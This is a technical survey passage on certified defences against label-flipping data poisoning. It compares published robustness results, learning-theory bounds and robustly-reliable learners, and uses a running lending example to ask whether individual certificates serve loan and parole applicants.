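Rosenfeld and colleagues ran the same method on four other datasets. The table gives certified accuracy at the lowest and highest noise levels they report for each.

| Data | Training examples | Noise $q$ | 1 flip | 10 flips | 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 0.0001 | 89.5% | 86.7% | 51.7% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 0.05 | 93.7% | 78.3% | 32.0% |
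| IMDB film reviews | 25,000 | 0.01 | 62.7% | 59.8% | 53.9% |
| IMDB film reviews | 25,000 | 0.1 | 75.9% | 70.3% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.012 | 71.8% | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.1 | 70.4% | 68.8% | 53.8% |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 60,000 | 0.0125 | 56.9% | 56.9% | 52.1% |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 60,000 | 0.05 | 55.0% | 54.9% | 49.5% |

The case for certification is stronger on the Dogfish photographs than on the digits, because the undefended classifier there is so fragile. After one flip it is still right on up to 93.7% of the photographs, but after 10 flips this falls to 29.3%, and after 25 to 0.5%. The certified classifier with the least noise keeps 80.8% at 25 flips, which is 1.4% of the labels. The paper gives no exact accuracies without an attack. If the gap is about the same as the four points at one flip, the break-even share at 25 flips is only about 5%.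 (The 93.7% for $q=0.05$ at one flip is identical to the undefended classifier's figure and out of line with the lower noise levels, so it may be a copying error.)

The film reviews are the clearest case of classifiers with similar accuracy but different certified accuracy. Non-robust accuracy is 79.1% at $q=0.01$ and 79.0% at $q=0.1$, but certified accuracy against a single flip is about 63% at $q=0.01$ and 76% at $q=0.1$. By 300 flips the order has reversed, with 44.1% at $q=0.01$ and 21.4% at $q=0.1$.

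Some of the review figures are also uncertain. Every certified accuracy at $q=0.01$ equals a whole number divided by 102, and those at 0.025 and 0.05 fit denominators of 143 and 262. This suggests Rosenfeld and colleagues certified only small samples of the 25,000 test reviews at these noise levels, perhaps because the calculation requires very high numerical precision when there is little noise. With only 102 reviews, the 63% could easily be off by nine points, so part of the gap between 79% accuracy and 63% certified accuracy might be due to chance.

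On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy starts at 71.8% but falls to half by about 175 flips, or 0.35% of the labels. By 400 flips it is 12.0%, barely above the 10% that always guessing the same one of the ten classes would get. On MNIST 1/7, the 94.5% classifier's certified accuracy doesn't fall to half until attackers have flipped between 8% and 12% of the labels.

The results for all ten MNIST digits show how much the 94.5% depends on good features. With all ten digits in the task, Rosenfeld and colleagues had no others on which to train a helper network, so they used 30 features extracted without labels. Levine and Feizi put the resulting clean accuracy at under 60%. Ten digits are harder to distinguish than two, but the partition votes described earlier were 93% to 96% accurate on the same task. The loss of 4.6 points on one pair of digits is therefore a poor predictor of the loss on other tasks,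 even with the same method and the same kind of image.

### Better figures since 2020

Later methods have improved on these results, but many of the improvements are on other tasks or against other attackers. *Run-Off Election* (2023) refines how an ensemble counts its votes and reports certifying 0.15 to 3.49 percentage points more of the images, depending on the size of the attack. These gains are for all ten MNIST digits and an attacker who can change the data in any way, so they can't be compared with the label-flip figures for 1 and 7. Sosnin and colleagues consider label flips, but also on all ten digits.

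Jia and colleagues' bagging result on 1 and 7 is easier to compare. Its certified accuracy is 96.95% with 50 poisoned examples. Their attacker can alter whole examples as well as labels, so these certificates also cover 50 label flips, where Rosenfeld and colleagues' method has a certified accuracy between 89.2% and 93.2%. Bagging's ordinary accuracy must also be at least 96.95%, which means at most 66 errors on the test set instead of 119. The comparison slightly favours bagging, because its certificates have a small chance of being wrong, and the paper's text gives no figure for hundreds of flips. Still, on these digits, a defence can be certified against a more powerful attacker and lose at most about two points of accuracy.

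The specialised partition vote of Levine and Feizi has 95.5% accuracy and certificates against 5,952 label flips. These results can be compared directly because they use the same digits and the same label-flipping attacker. The method first sorts the training images into two clusters without looking at the labels, then uses the labels only to decide which cluster is the ones and which is the sevens. The certificate implies that about 12,456 training images support the correct assignment and 551 support the wrong one.

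The predictions therefore either all change at once or don't change at all. With 5,953 well-chosen flips, the attacker would swap the names of the two clusters, and accuracy would drop from 95.5% to 4.5%. Fewer flips would change no predictions. Without an attack, the method is only slightly more accurate than Rosenfeld and colleagues', with about 97 errors instead of 119, but its accuracy does not decline as the attack grows below that threshold. By the same rough calculation as before, the share of people attackers would have to target for the method to match the undefended classifier is at most about 7% at 500 flips and 4% at 1,000.

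## How much accuracy must be given up: results from learning theory

The 4.6-point drop on the digits 1 and 7 came partly from one classifier's design. Learning theorists study whether any possible method could avoid the loss altogether. The answer depends mainly on how much of the data the attacker can change and how flexible the lender's rules are.

### Flexible rules and perfect rules

Theorists fix a class of rules that the lender is willing to consider and compare the lender's classifier with the best rule in that class. Suppose the class contains every rule of the form "approve anyone whose income is above a certain cut-off". Any one applicant can be approved or refused by choosing a suitable cut-off, but no cut-off approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer.

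A class *shatters* a set of applicants if its rules can produce every possible combination of decisions about them. The *VC dimension* of the class, written $d$, is the size of the largest set it shatters. Income cut-offs have a VC dimension of 1. For linear classifiers with an adjustable cut-off, $d$ is one more than the number of features, so it is 76 for the 75 features in the Lending Club file. A class with a higher $d$ can fit more complicated patterns but needs more data.

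In the *realizable* case, some rule in the class is always right. For example, if everyone who earns more than $30,000 repays and everyone else defaults, the lender only has to find the cut-off. The *agnostic* case drops this assumption. Even the best cut-off might misjudge 10% of applicants, because some people with high incomes default. The natural measure is then the *excess error*, which is the lender's error minus the best rule's error.

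### Error and instability

Hanneke and colleagues relate the error under targeted attack, which allows a different attack on each person, to two simpler quantities. Let $E$ be the ordinary error without an attack, and let $I$ be the instability, which is the share of people whose decision some attack within the budget would change. Then

$$\max(E,\,I)\;\le\;\text{error under targeted attack}\;\le\;E+I .$$

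If the ordinary error $E$ is 5% and the instability $I$ is 20%, the error under attack is between 20% and 25%. It is at least $E$ because the attacker can leave the data alone. It is also at least $I$ because, when there are only two possible decisions, an attacker who can change a decision can force the wrong one. It is at most $E+I$ because any decision that is wrong after an attack was either wrong before the attack or changed by it. A good defence therefore has to keep both $E$ and $I$ low.

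### A small group that may be genuine

Gao and colleagues proved that in some realizable problems a very accurate classifier must be fragile. Their examples lie on two circles, one directly above the other, with positive labels on the upper circle and negative labels on the lower one. A horizontal plane between the circles separates them perfectly. The attacker picks a target and flips the labels in a short arc around it and in the diametrically opposite arc on the other circle. A tilted plane fits the altered labels perfectly. The poisoned data look just like clean data from a population in which the two arcs have those labels.

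A lender would face the same difficulty if its records showed that every borrower from one small town had defaulted, because the records might be true or an attacker might have falsified them. If the classifier relies on such records, an attacker can change the decision for any applicant by falsifying the records of that applicant's town. If it ignores them, its predictions for the town will be wrong whenever the records are true. Protection against targeted attacks therefore reduces accuracy on small groups that really are different.

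Gao and colleagues' calculation gives a rough size for this loss of accuracy. Suppose a lender wants at most 10% of its decisions to be wrong under targeted attacks that flip up to 3% of the labels. Then for some population that a linear rule can classify perfectly, the lender's error without any attack must be at least about 0.9%, however much data it collects. Conversely, if a classifier's error without an attack is almost always below one in 60,000 on these problems, an attacker who can flip 1% of the labels, choosing different flips for each target, can make it misjudge about 99% of cases.

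The loss of accuracy can disappear as the data grows if the attacker's budget grows more slowly. For $n$ examples and a budget of $b$ changes, Gao and colleagues use partition voting with $\sqrt{bn}$ groups. Suppose the budget is $\sqrt n$. A lender with 10,000 loans then faces 100 changes and makes 1,000 groups of 10 loans, so the attacker can affect at most a tenth of the groups. With 100 million loans, the attacker can make 10,000 changes, but the lender has a million groups of 100 loans, and the attacker can affect at most a hundredth of them. Each group's model is more accurate because it learns from more loans, and the attacker controls a smaller share of the votes. In the realizable case, the share of decisions that are both correct and certified against the whole budget approaches 100%.

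If the attacker does not know the lender's random choices, even a single classifier trained on a small random sample is enough. In the larger example, a sample of 100 loans has at most a 1% chance of including an altered one. However, this version gives no certificates.

In practice, whether an attacker's budget grows more slowly than the dataset depends on how the attacker gains access to the data. A dishonest clerk who can alter 100 records becomes less of a threat as the dataset grows, but someone who controls 1% of the user accounts that supply the data does not, because the number of records they control grows too.

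### A fixed share of the data

Hanneke and colleagues showed that when an attacker can change a fixed share $\eta$ of the training examples, the best achievable error in the realizable case is $d\eta$, up to a constant factor.

A form of partition voting with about $7\eta n$ groups achieves this rate. For 10,000 loans and a 1% budget, that is 700 groups of about 14 loans. The attacker's 100 changes reach about a seventh of the groups, so he can overturn a correct vote only if more than a third of the groups were already wrong about the applicant. That is rare if the typical group is accurate. A suitable learning method trained on $k$ examples has an average error of at most $d/(k+1)$, which leads to a bound of $42d\eta$ on the error under attack. More data would give the lender more groups but not larger ones, so it would not improve the bound.

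The vote among 700 linear classifiers is not a linear classifier, so a lender that wanted a single linear scorecard, perhaps to explain its refusals, would have to accept a weaker guarantee of $20d^3\eta$. It is not known whether the cubic dependence on $d$ is necessary.

No method can improve on the $d\eta$ rate for every population, and an example shows why. Suppose 95% of applicants belong to one common type and 0.5% to each of ten rare types. People of the same type always have the same outcome, but one type's outcome gives no clue to another's. The lender's rules must allow every combination of outcomes for the 11 types, so $d=11$.

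Suppose also that each rare type accounts for exactly 50 of the lender's 10,000 loans. An attacker with a 1% budget can change 100 labels, more than enough to relabel all 50 loans of his target's type. The lender will see 50 repayments or 50 defaults, whichever the attacker chooses, and can learn nothing from them about the target. If each rare type was equally likely to repay or default, no method could be right, on average, about more than half of the applicants from rare types. The error under targeted attack would be at least 2.5% of all applicants, and it would double if there were twice as many rare types.

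### The price of protecting each person

An untargeted attacker has to choose one set of flips for everybody. In the same example, suppose the lender predicts the more common label for each type. Reversing the prediction for one rare type takes 26 flips, so 100 flips can reverse the predictions for three types, or 1.5% of applicants. Adding more rare types of the same size would not increase this damage, because 100 flips would still be enough for only three.

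The general results for untargeted attacks follow the same pattern. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard models. In *malicious noise*, each example has probability $\eta$ of falling under the attacker's control, so he can replace only a random subset. In *nasty noise*, the attacker sees the whole dataset and chooses which examples to corrupt, up to about $\eta n$ of the $n$ examples.

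In both models, a lender with enough data and unlimited computing time can reduce its error to the order of $\eta$ for any class with a finite VC dimension $d$. For methods that use no random numbers, Blanc and colleagues give the best guaranteed error as $\eta/(1-\eta)$ under malicious noise (Kearns and Li, 1993) and $2\eta$ under nasty noise (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002). With a 1% budget, these are 1.01% and 2%. A more flexible class needs more data, but the final error does not grow with $d$.

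Hanneke and colleagues' attacker is essentially the one in the nasty-noise model, except that he knows whose decision he wants to affect. In theory, therefore, protecting each individual raises the error from $\eta$ to $d\eta$. For linear rules on 75 features, this is a 76-fold increase, ignoring constants.

The comparison does not account for computing time. The rates for untargeted attacks come from searching the whole class for the rule that agrees with the most labels, which is usually impractical. Blanc and colleagues show that the type of noise matters more for fast algorithms, at least when they are designed for one known distribution of features. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, fast algorithms for some problems can tolerate many times more malicious noise than nasty noise.

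### When no rule is perfect

Lending belongs to the agnostic case, because borrowers with identical records can have different outcomes. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved that the smallest excess error any method can guarantee in this case is of order $\sqrt{d\eta}$, up to logarithmic factors. For small budgets this is much larger than $d\eta$. With $d=10$ and a 0.1% budget, $d\eta$ is 1% and $\sqrt{d\eta}$ is 10%.

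Their argument starts from a problem introduced by Hanneke and colleagues, which is like guessing the toss of a biased coin. All applicants look alike, and a share $p$ of them repay. The lender does not know $p$ and has to predict the next outcome from those of past loans. Without an attack, it can predict whichever outcome is more common, and its error approaches the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. The attacker knows whether the next applicant will repay, and flips up to a share $\eta$ of the past outcomes to make the prediction wrong.

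Let $F(p)$ be the probability that the lender predicts "repay" after seeing untampered outcomes with a repayment rate of $p$. Take a budget of 1%, so that $\sqrt\eta$ is 10 percentage points. To do well without an attack, the lender should almost always predict "default" when $p$ is 40% and "repay" when $p$ is 60%. So $F$ has to rise from near 0 to near 1 as $p$ rises by 20 points, an average of about 0.1 for every two points. $F$ must therefore rise by at least about 0.1 over some two-point interval in this range.

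The attacker does the most harm when the true rate is in the middle of that interval. If the next applicant will repay, he flips enough outcomes to lower the apparent rate by one point, and if she will default, he raises it by one point. Suppose the true rate is 50%. The lender's error is then

$$\tfrac12\big(1-F(49\%)\big)+\tfrac12F(51\%)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big(F(51\%)-F(49\%)\big),$$

which is about 55%. The best possible error is 50%, so tampering with 1% of the records has cost five points. The lender could make $F$ rise more gently, which would leave the attacker less to gain, but it would then make more mistakes at rates like 40% and 60% when nobody attacks. At the best compromise, the loss is still of order $\sqrt\eta$.

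An attacker who did not know whether the next loan would be repaid would have to push the apparent rate in the same direction in both cases. He could mislead a lender that predicts the more common outcome only if $p$ was within a percentage point of 50%, where the wrong choice lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points. The targeted model assumes that the attacker knows the outcome, which overstates his power in the case of loans, since nobody knows in advance whether an applicant will repay.

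The VC dimension matters when there are $d$ equally common types of applicant, each with its own repayment rate. The attacker uses his whole budget on loans of his target's type. If the lender's 10,000 loans are split equally among ten types, 100 flips are 1% of all the records but 10% of the 1,000 loans of the target's type. The attacker's effective budget rises from $\eta$ to $d\eta$, so the loss rises from about $\sqrt\eta$ to about $\sqrt{d\eta}$.

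This argument has a gap, because the lender might infer one type's repayment rate from a pattern in the others. Chornomaz and colleagues close it by drawing each type's rate independently at random, from a distribution that is hard for every method. They also show that, for any method, a single population can keep causing a loss of this size however much data the lender collects.

### Why the lender needs random numbers

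The papers give accounts that appear to conflict of how much error an attacker can force on *deterministic* methods, which use no random numbers. Hanneke and colleagues state that the attacker can force an error at least twice that of the best rule. Chornomaz and colleagues say the same work by Hanneke and colleagues shows that the attacker can force an error close to 100%.

Both descriptions are correct. For a deterministic method that gives sensible answers when everyone repays or everyone defaults, there is some repayment rate at which it predicts "repay" half the time. At that rate, a small number of flips is almost always enough to change its answer. Suppose a lender with 10,000 loans predicts the more common outcome, and the true repayment rate is 50%. The number of repaid loans is usually within 100 of 5,000, so an attacker with 100 flips can make the lender wrong about 98% of the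 time. The best rule is wrong 50% of the time, and its error in this problem can never be higher than that, so an error close to 100% is always at least about twice the best rule's error.

These failures occur when outcomes are close to a coin toss. Hanneke and colleagues also prove that a deterministic vote keeps the error under attack below a constant multiple of the best rule's error, plus a term of order $d\eta$. This bound is useful if the best rule is rarely wrong, but the constant has to be at least 2, so when the best rule is wrong half the time the bound is at least 1 and guarantees nothing.

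Randomness helps by making the lender's answer change more gradually. In the problem with one type of applicant, the lender could draw 100 of its 10,000 past outcomes at random and follow the majority. On average, one of the attacker's 100 flips would land in the sample. A single flip changes the majority only if the sample is almost tied, which happens about 8% of the time when the repayment rate is 50%.

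For more complicated classes, Chornomaz and colleagues choose a rule at random, with probability proportional to $e^{-tL}$, where $L$ is the rule's error rate on the training data and $t$ is a constant. More accurate rules are more likely to be chosen, but changing a few records alters the probabilities only slightly. The technique is also used in differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a result.

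For a finite class of $K$ rules, their bounds separate the accuracy lost to the defence from the damage done by the attacker. The excess error without an attack is at most $\sqrt{\eta\log K}+4\sqrt{\log(2K)/n}$, and the instability is at most $4\sqrt{\eta\log K}$. Suppose a lender has a million loans and 1,000 candidate rules, and an attacker can change 100 of the loans. Without an attack, the lender's error would be at most 3.7 percentage points above that of the best rule, and targeted attacks could add at most another 10.5 points.

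Individual certificates require repeatable predictions, and Chornomaz and colleagues show that a randomized method can provide them if the lender makes the random choice in advance. The lender draws one number between 0 and 1, and predicts "repay" for an applicant whenever that number is no higher than the randomized method's probability of predicting "repay". The bound on average error still holds if the attacker sees the number, as long as the population of applicants does not depend on it.

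### From worst cases to actual data

All these rates describe the hardest population for each method, and the constants are loose. In the realizable case, Hanneke and colleagues prove an upper limit of $42d\eta$ and a lower limit of $d\eta/32$ (or 1%, if smaller). The upper limit can be more than a thousand times the lower one. For a linear classifier with 75 features and 10,000 loans, the upper limit is below 100% only if the attacker can change at most three loans. The lower limit exceeds the $2\eta$ rate for nasty noise only when $d$ is above 64, although the example with ten rare types shows a gap at $d=11$.

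The agnostic bounds are even further from practical use. Chornomaz and colleagues give an upper limit of $36\sqrt{d\eta}\,\log(e/d\eta)$ on the excess error. For the same linear classifier, this limit falls below 100% only if the attacker controls fewer than about one record in 17 million.

On MNIST 1/7, 500 flips are 3.8% of the training labels, and Rosenfeld and colleagues' classifier used 50 features, so $d\eta$ is about 1.9. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the worst-case rate gives no useful guarantee at this budget. Yet the classifier correctly classified and certified 74.7% of the test images. The digits are much easier than the worst case, in which each rare type has few examples and the other types give no information about it. The attacker has to outweigh the thousands of training images that resemble any given 1 or 7. The theorems therefore do not show that the 4.6-point loss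 on these digits was necessary.

Gao and colleagues show how much less accuracy must be given up when the population is favourable. They assume that the examples are spread evenly in every direction around a central point, and that a flat boundary through that point separates the classes perfectly. With enough data, a single linear classifier can then be correct and certified on all but about $5\eta\sqrt d$ of cases, a fraction that still grows with the number of features $d$. For 75 features and a budget $\eta$ of 0.1%, this fraction is about 4%, whereas the worst-case limit of $42d\eta$ is above 100%.

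### Are more accurate models easier targets?

Gao and colleagues also tested targeted poisoning on all ten MNIST digits, with 60,000 training images. For each test image, their attack added copies of that image to the training set, labelled with the model's second-ranked label. They tested logistic regression, several neural networks, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the most common label among the closest training images. The neural networks, which were highly accurate on clean data, tended to be less robust. Gao and colleagues suggest that an attacker can more easily change a single prediction when the model fits its training data closely or partly memorises it.

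The evidence for this explanation is limited because it comes from one simple attack on one dataset. The attack adds copies of the test image, which is likely to be especially effective against models that memorise. The models might rank differently under a different attack.

The nearest-neighbour results are firmer, because Gao and colleagues could calculate exactly how many training images an attacker would have to replace to make each prediction wrong. Consulting more neighbours increased this number almost proportionally and slightly reduced accuracy on clean data. With many neighbours, the classifier was still about 80% accurate when the attacker could replace 100 training images for each test image.

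For one neural network, they also tried to reduce overfitting with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and with regularization. Both improved accuracy on clean data but reduced it under attack. Regularization had the opposite effects in Rosenfeld and colleagues' classifier.

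## Certifying that a decision is correct

A lender can wrongly refuse a creditworthy borrower and still have a certificate that the refusal would have survived 40 label flips. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) describes a learner that can certify that a decision is correct. This *robustly-reliable learner* gives each applicant a predicted label and a level $\eta$. The label is correct as long as the true rule belongs to the class of rules the lender is considering and the attacker has changed at most a fraction $\eta$ of the training data, even if the attacker chose every change to affect that one applicant.

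A lender that refuses everybody makes stable decisions, but it could not guarantee that they are correct unless "refuse everybody" were the only rule in its class.

### Answering only where the plausible rules agree

Take the realizable case, in which some rule in the class $\mathcal H$ is right about everyone. That rule makes no errors on the clean data. If the attacker changed at most a fraction $\eta$ of the records, it makes errors on at most a fraction $\eta$ of the data $\tilde S$ that the lender received. The lender doesn't know which rule it is, but it must be in the set

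$$\mathcal H_\eta(\tilde S)=\{h\in\mathcal H:\ h \text{ misclassifies at most a fraction } \eta \text{ of } \tilde S\}.$$

If every rule in this set gives an applicant the same label, the true rule does too, so the label is correct. The applicants on whom all these rules agree make up the *agreement region*, and the rest make up the *disagreement region*. The learner reports the largest $\eta$ at which the applicant is still in the agreement region. If no such $\eta$ exists, it *abstains*, meaning it gives no guaranteed answer.

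Suppose the incomes in the lender's 10,000 records are spaced $10 apart, from $0 to $100,000. Everyone who earned $30,000 or more repaid, and everyone else defaulted. The lender knows that an income cut-off separates the two groups but not where it is, and it wants to allow for 100 changed records (1%).

If nobody has tampered with the data, cut-offs of $29,000 and $31,000 each misclassify 100 loans. Every cut-off between them is therefore possible. All of them approve an applicant who earns $42,000 and refuse one who earns $20,000, so both get a guaranteed answer. An applicant who earns $30,400 does not, but she would if the lender allowed for only 39 changed records.

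An attacker can take guarantees away. Suppose he relabels half of the 200 loans between $30,000 and $32,000 as defaults. Cut-offs of $30,000 and $32,000 now misclassify 100 loans each, so the lender can't rule out either. An applicant on $31,500 therefore loses the guarantee of a correct decision she would have had, though the lender doesn't guarantee her a wrong one. The last column of the table shows everyone who could lose a guarantee to some attack.

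| Budget $\eta$ | Records changed | No guarantee, data untouched | No guarantee under some attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | $29,900–$30,100 (0.2% of applicants) | $29,800–$30,200 (0.4%) |
| 1% | 100 | $29,000–$31,000 (2%) | $28,000–$32,000 (4%) |
| 5% | 500 | $25,000–$35,000 (10%) | $20,000–$40,000 (20%) |
| 10% | 1,000 | $20,000–$40,000 (20%) | $10,000–$50,000 (40%) |

### Why no learner can do better

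After that attack, the records look exactly as they would if the true cut-off were $32,000 and the attacker had relabelled 100 defaults as repaid. So any answer the lender guaranteed at the 1% level to the applicant earning $31,500 would be wrong in one of the two cases.

Balcan and colleagues turn this into a general limit. No robustly-reliable learner can give an applicant a guaranteed answer under every attack within the budget if some rule disagrees with the true rule about her and differs from it on at most $2\eta$ of the clean data. Their learner can give everyone else a guaranteed answer, so the upper and lower bounds match.

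The lender can't see the true rule, but it can cautiously estimate from its data who will keep the guarantee. If all rules with an error of at most $3\eta$ give an applicant the same decision, that applicant keeps the guarantee under any attack within the budget. On the untouched loan data with a 1% budget, this covers everyone outside $27,000 to $33,000, so the lender would know before using the system that an attacker could leave at most 6% of applicants without an answer.

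### Testing one applicant

The lender can certify a decision without listing all the plausible rules. For the applicant on $31,500, it adds 10,001 copies of her application to the untouched data, all labelled "repaid", and finds the rule with the fewest errors. The copies outnumber the 10,000 real records, so this rule must approve her. A cut-off of $30,000 does so with no errors on the real records. The lender then repeats this with the copies labelled "defaulted". The cut-off now has to rise above $31,500, which misclassifies about 150 real loans. The answer is therefore "repay", guaranteed against up to 149 changed records.

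This requires training twice for every applicant, and each time the training must find the rule with the fewest errors, which is generally impractical for linear rules. Balcan and colleagues give a faster method for linear rules when the features follow a bell curve or a similar distribution and the attacker controls only a random subset of the records. The method finds one accurate rule and gives no guarantee for applicants close to that rule's boundary.

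The share of people who get a guaranteed answer falls as the number of features grows. For linear rules with nine features spread evenly through a ball, Balcan and colleagues calculate that a lender with 1% of its data poisoned could still give guaranteed answers to over 80% of applicants. With 75 features, the same formula guarantees this for only 43%. Both figures assume enough data to measure every rule's error to within 0.1 percentage points, which takes millions of examples.

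The lender can also show an applicant why her answer is right. *Proofs as Explanations* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) uses a small subset of the training data to prove the label under the same two assumptions. For the applicant on $42,000, the lender could produce 101 repaid loans to people who earned less than she does. Any cut-off that refused her would misclassify all 101, and the attacker can have changed only 100. The amount of data the lender must collect grows with the attacker's budget and with how close the applicant is to the boundary. To have 101 repaid loans to people with incomes between the true cut-off and the applicant's, the lender needs about 840 records for the applicant on $42,000 but about 6,700 for the one on $31,500.

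### The price is abstention

In this example, the lender gets its guarantees by leaving some people without an answer. It can always avoid mistakes by abstaining more often, so a fair measure has to count both mistakes and abstentions. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) study a learner that sees cases one at a time. An attacker inserts some of the cases, but all of them have true labels. Edelman and Goel count every wrong answer and every abstention on a genuine case.

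For one very simple class, with a VC dimension of 1, they prove that any learner that doesn't know the distribution of genuine cases has an expected total of at least order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ cases. If the learner knows the distribution fully, the total can grow as slowly as $\log T$. For 10,000 cases, ignoring constants, these totals are 100 and about 9. A lender that can't tell which of its past applications were genuine faces the larger one.

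### When no rule is perfect

Balcan and colleagues also give a version for the agnostic case, where even the best rule in the class may make errors on the clean data. The lender must know an upper limit $\nu$ on that rule's error, and it answers only when all rules with an error of at most $\eta+\nu$ on the received data agree about the person. A guaranteed answer can be wrong, but only if every rule in the class with an error of at most $\nu$ on the clean data would also be wrong about that person.

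This guarantee is much weaker for loans. Suppose the chance of repayment rises steadily from 35% for people with no income to 85% at $100,000, and passes 50% at $30,000. The best cut-off is still $30,000, but it gives the wrong prediction for about 35.5% of people. Moving the cut-off makes little difference to the error, because people near it are almost equally likely to repay or default. With a 1% budget and untouched data, the lender would have to abstain between about $15,900 and $44,100, or on 28% of applicants instead of 2%. Allowing for the worst attack, the range widens to $10,000 to $50,000. An applicant with an income of $60,000 still gets a guaranteed prediction of "repay", even though 35% of people with that income default.

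Real data about people can be just as ambiguous. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) studied linear rules for predicting reoffending on the COMPAS data, a set of criminal records published by the news organisation ProPublica. They fitted, for each person, the most accurate rule that gives the opposite answer, which is almost the same as the test for one applicant. Rules within one percentage point of the best rule's error gave conflicting predictions for 44% of people. With these linear rules, a 1% budget and $\nu$ set to the best rule's error, the agnostic learner would therefore have to abstain on the same 44%, even if nobody had tampered with the data.

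### Very flexible rules

Flexible classes of rules cause a different problem, which Blum and Saless (2025) describe in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*. If two rules fit the training data perfectly but disagree about an applicant, the learner must abstain. Suppose the lender's rules may switch between "approve" and "refuse" at any number of incomes. If no past applicant had an income of exactly $42,003, one rule can fit every past loan and approve that income, while another fits every past loan and refuses it. The lender would have to abstain on almost everybody whose income did not appear in its records.

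One remedy is to measure each rule's complexity. Given a budget of $b$ forged examples added to the data, a *regularized robustly-reliable learner* returns a label and two complexity levels, $c_{\text{low}}$ and $c_{\text{high}}$. Among the rules that make at most $b$ mistakes on the data, the simplest that gives this label has complexity $c_{\text{low}}$, and the simplest that gives a different label has complexity $c_{\text{high}}$. The label is correct if the attacker added at most $b$ examples and the true rule's complexity is below $c_{\text{high}}$.

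Suppose complexity is measured by the number of switches, and up to 100 loans may be forged. The applicant on $42,003 then gets the answer "repay", with levels of 1 and 3. A rule with one switch, a single cut-off, can approve her, but a rule that refuses her without making too many mistakes needs three. The lender can trust the answer if it believes that the true rule has fewer than three switches.

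Blum and Saless work through a small example with positive and negative points along a line. The guarantee for one new point changes with the budget:

| Forged examples allowed for | Label | Correct if the true rule switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | positive | fewer than 9 times |
| 2 | positive | fewer than 5 times |
| 5 | positive | fewer than 2 times |
| 6 | abstains | – |
| 7 or 8 | negative | never |

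Allowing more mistakes in the data requires a stronger assumption about how simple the true rule is, and eventually reverses the answer. With seven mistakes allowed, the rule "always negative" fits the data, and no rule is simpler.

A lender also needs more data when the true rule is more complicated. Suppose it allows for 100 forged loans and wants a 95% chance of covering 95% of applicants. By the formula in the proof, it needs about 9,300 genuine loans if the true rule switches once and about 28,800 if it switches three times.

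The general method solves a new optimisation problem for each applicant, though there are shortcuts for some measures of complexity. When the measure is the number of switches, the lender can prepare tables in advance and then answer each applicant in time proportional to $b$. Under another measure, a rule is less complex when it leaves a wider gap between the boundary and every example, including the new one. For this measure, Blum and Saless give an efficient method for two classes and prove that the problem is NP-hard for three or more. They acknowledge that in general the guarantees can require a great deal of computation.

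### Can anyone know the true rule's class?

The lender can test part of the assumption. If no rule in the class fits the received data within the budget, either the class is wrong or the attacker changed more than the lender allowed for. But a good fit does not prove that the class is right. Suppose everyone who earns $30,000 or more repays, except people who earn between $60,000 and $60,500, who all default. The best cut-off misclassifies 50 of the 10,000 loans, which is within a budget of 100. An applicant who earns $60,200 would then get a guaranteed "repay" at a level of almost 30%, because any cut-off that refused her would misclassify 3,000 loans. That answer would be wrong even with no attacker, so a high level is not evidence that the class is right. Counting how often a rule switches between "default" and "repay" at least makes the assumption visible here, since the true rule switches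 three times and a cut-off switches once.

Repayment also probably doesn't follow a single rule, since borrowers with identical records can have different outcomes. The individual guarantee doesn't require the new applicant to come from the same distribution as past borrowers, and *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) extends this kind of guarantee to tampered applications and changed populations. But the rule that connects features to outcomes must still be the same for the old loans and the new one, and a recession could move the cut-off.

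If repayment depends partly on chance, a lender could know at most each applicant's probability of repaying, and even that may be hard to determine. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) shows that competing models can give the same people substantially different risk estimates.

People may also disagree about what the clean labels would have been. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* gives the example of a company correcting a gender pay gap in salary records. The company could assume that women were underpaid by up to $10,000, or that men were overpaid by the same amount. Each assumption leads to a different set of possible clean datasets, and it is impossible to tell from the records alone which assumption is right.

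## Whether people awaiting a loan or parole decision are better served

Rosenfeld and colleagues call their framework "superior" for deciding who gets a loan or parole, because it gives each individual a guarantee. They make the case in a few sentences at the start and end of their paper. Spelled out, it has four premises:

- A guarantee about a whole population leaves some people exposed and does not identify them.
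- An institution that makes a sensitive decision about someone owes that person assurance about the decision.
- An individual certificate provides this assurance.
- The assurance is worth the accuracy it costs.

Rosenfeld and colleagues state the complaint about population guarantees openly and leave much of the rest implicit, but the conclusion needs all four.

### Exposed people whom nobody can identify

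If a defence guarantees correct decisions for a fraction $p$ of people, the remaining $1-p$ could get a wrong one, and Rosenfeld and colleagues reasonably object that nobody knows who they are. For the lender with a 5% error guarantee, up to 500 of 10,000 applicants could be in this group.

However, individual certificates also leave some people without a guarantee. On the digits 1 and 7, at least 19.8% of the certified classifier's predictions had no certificate against 500 label flips. But a lender would know which applicants lack a certificate, because it calculates a radius for each one before announcing the decision. This helps those applicants only if the lender treats their cases differently, for instance by having an employee decide them.

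The lender also still can't identify its mistakes, because some of the certified decisions will be wrong.

### What the institution owes each person

A lender that decides 10,000 applications can accept a low average error rate, but that rate is little comfort to an applicant if someone poisoned the data to change her decision. Criminal defendants have a similar claim to accuracy in their own cases. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court affirmed that they have a due process right to be sentenced on accurate information, including a right to check the information in the report the judge relies on.

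But the applicant doesn't know before she applies whether she will face an attack or an honest mistake. If she only wants the right decision, she should prefer the classifier that is least likely to get her case wrong, counting both kinds of error. When attacks are rare, that is the undefended classifier, because it is more accurate. On the digits, attackers with 500 flips might have to target as many as 14% of people before the certified classifier made fewer mistakes than the undefended one.

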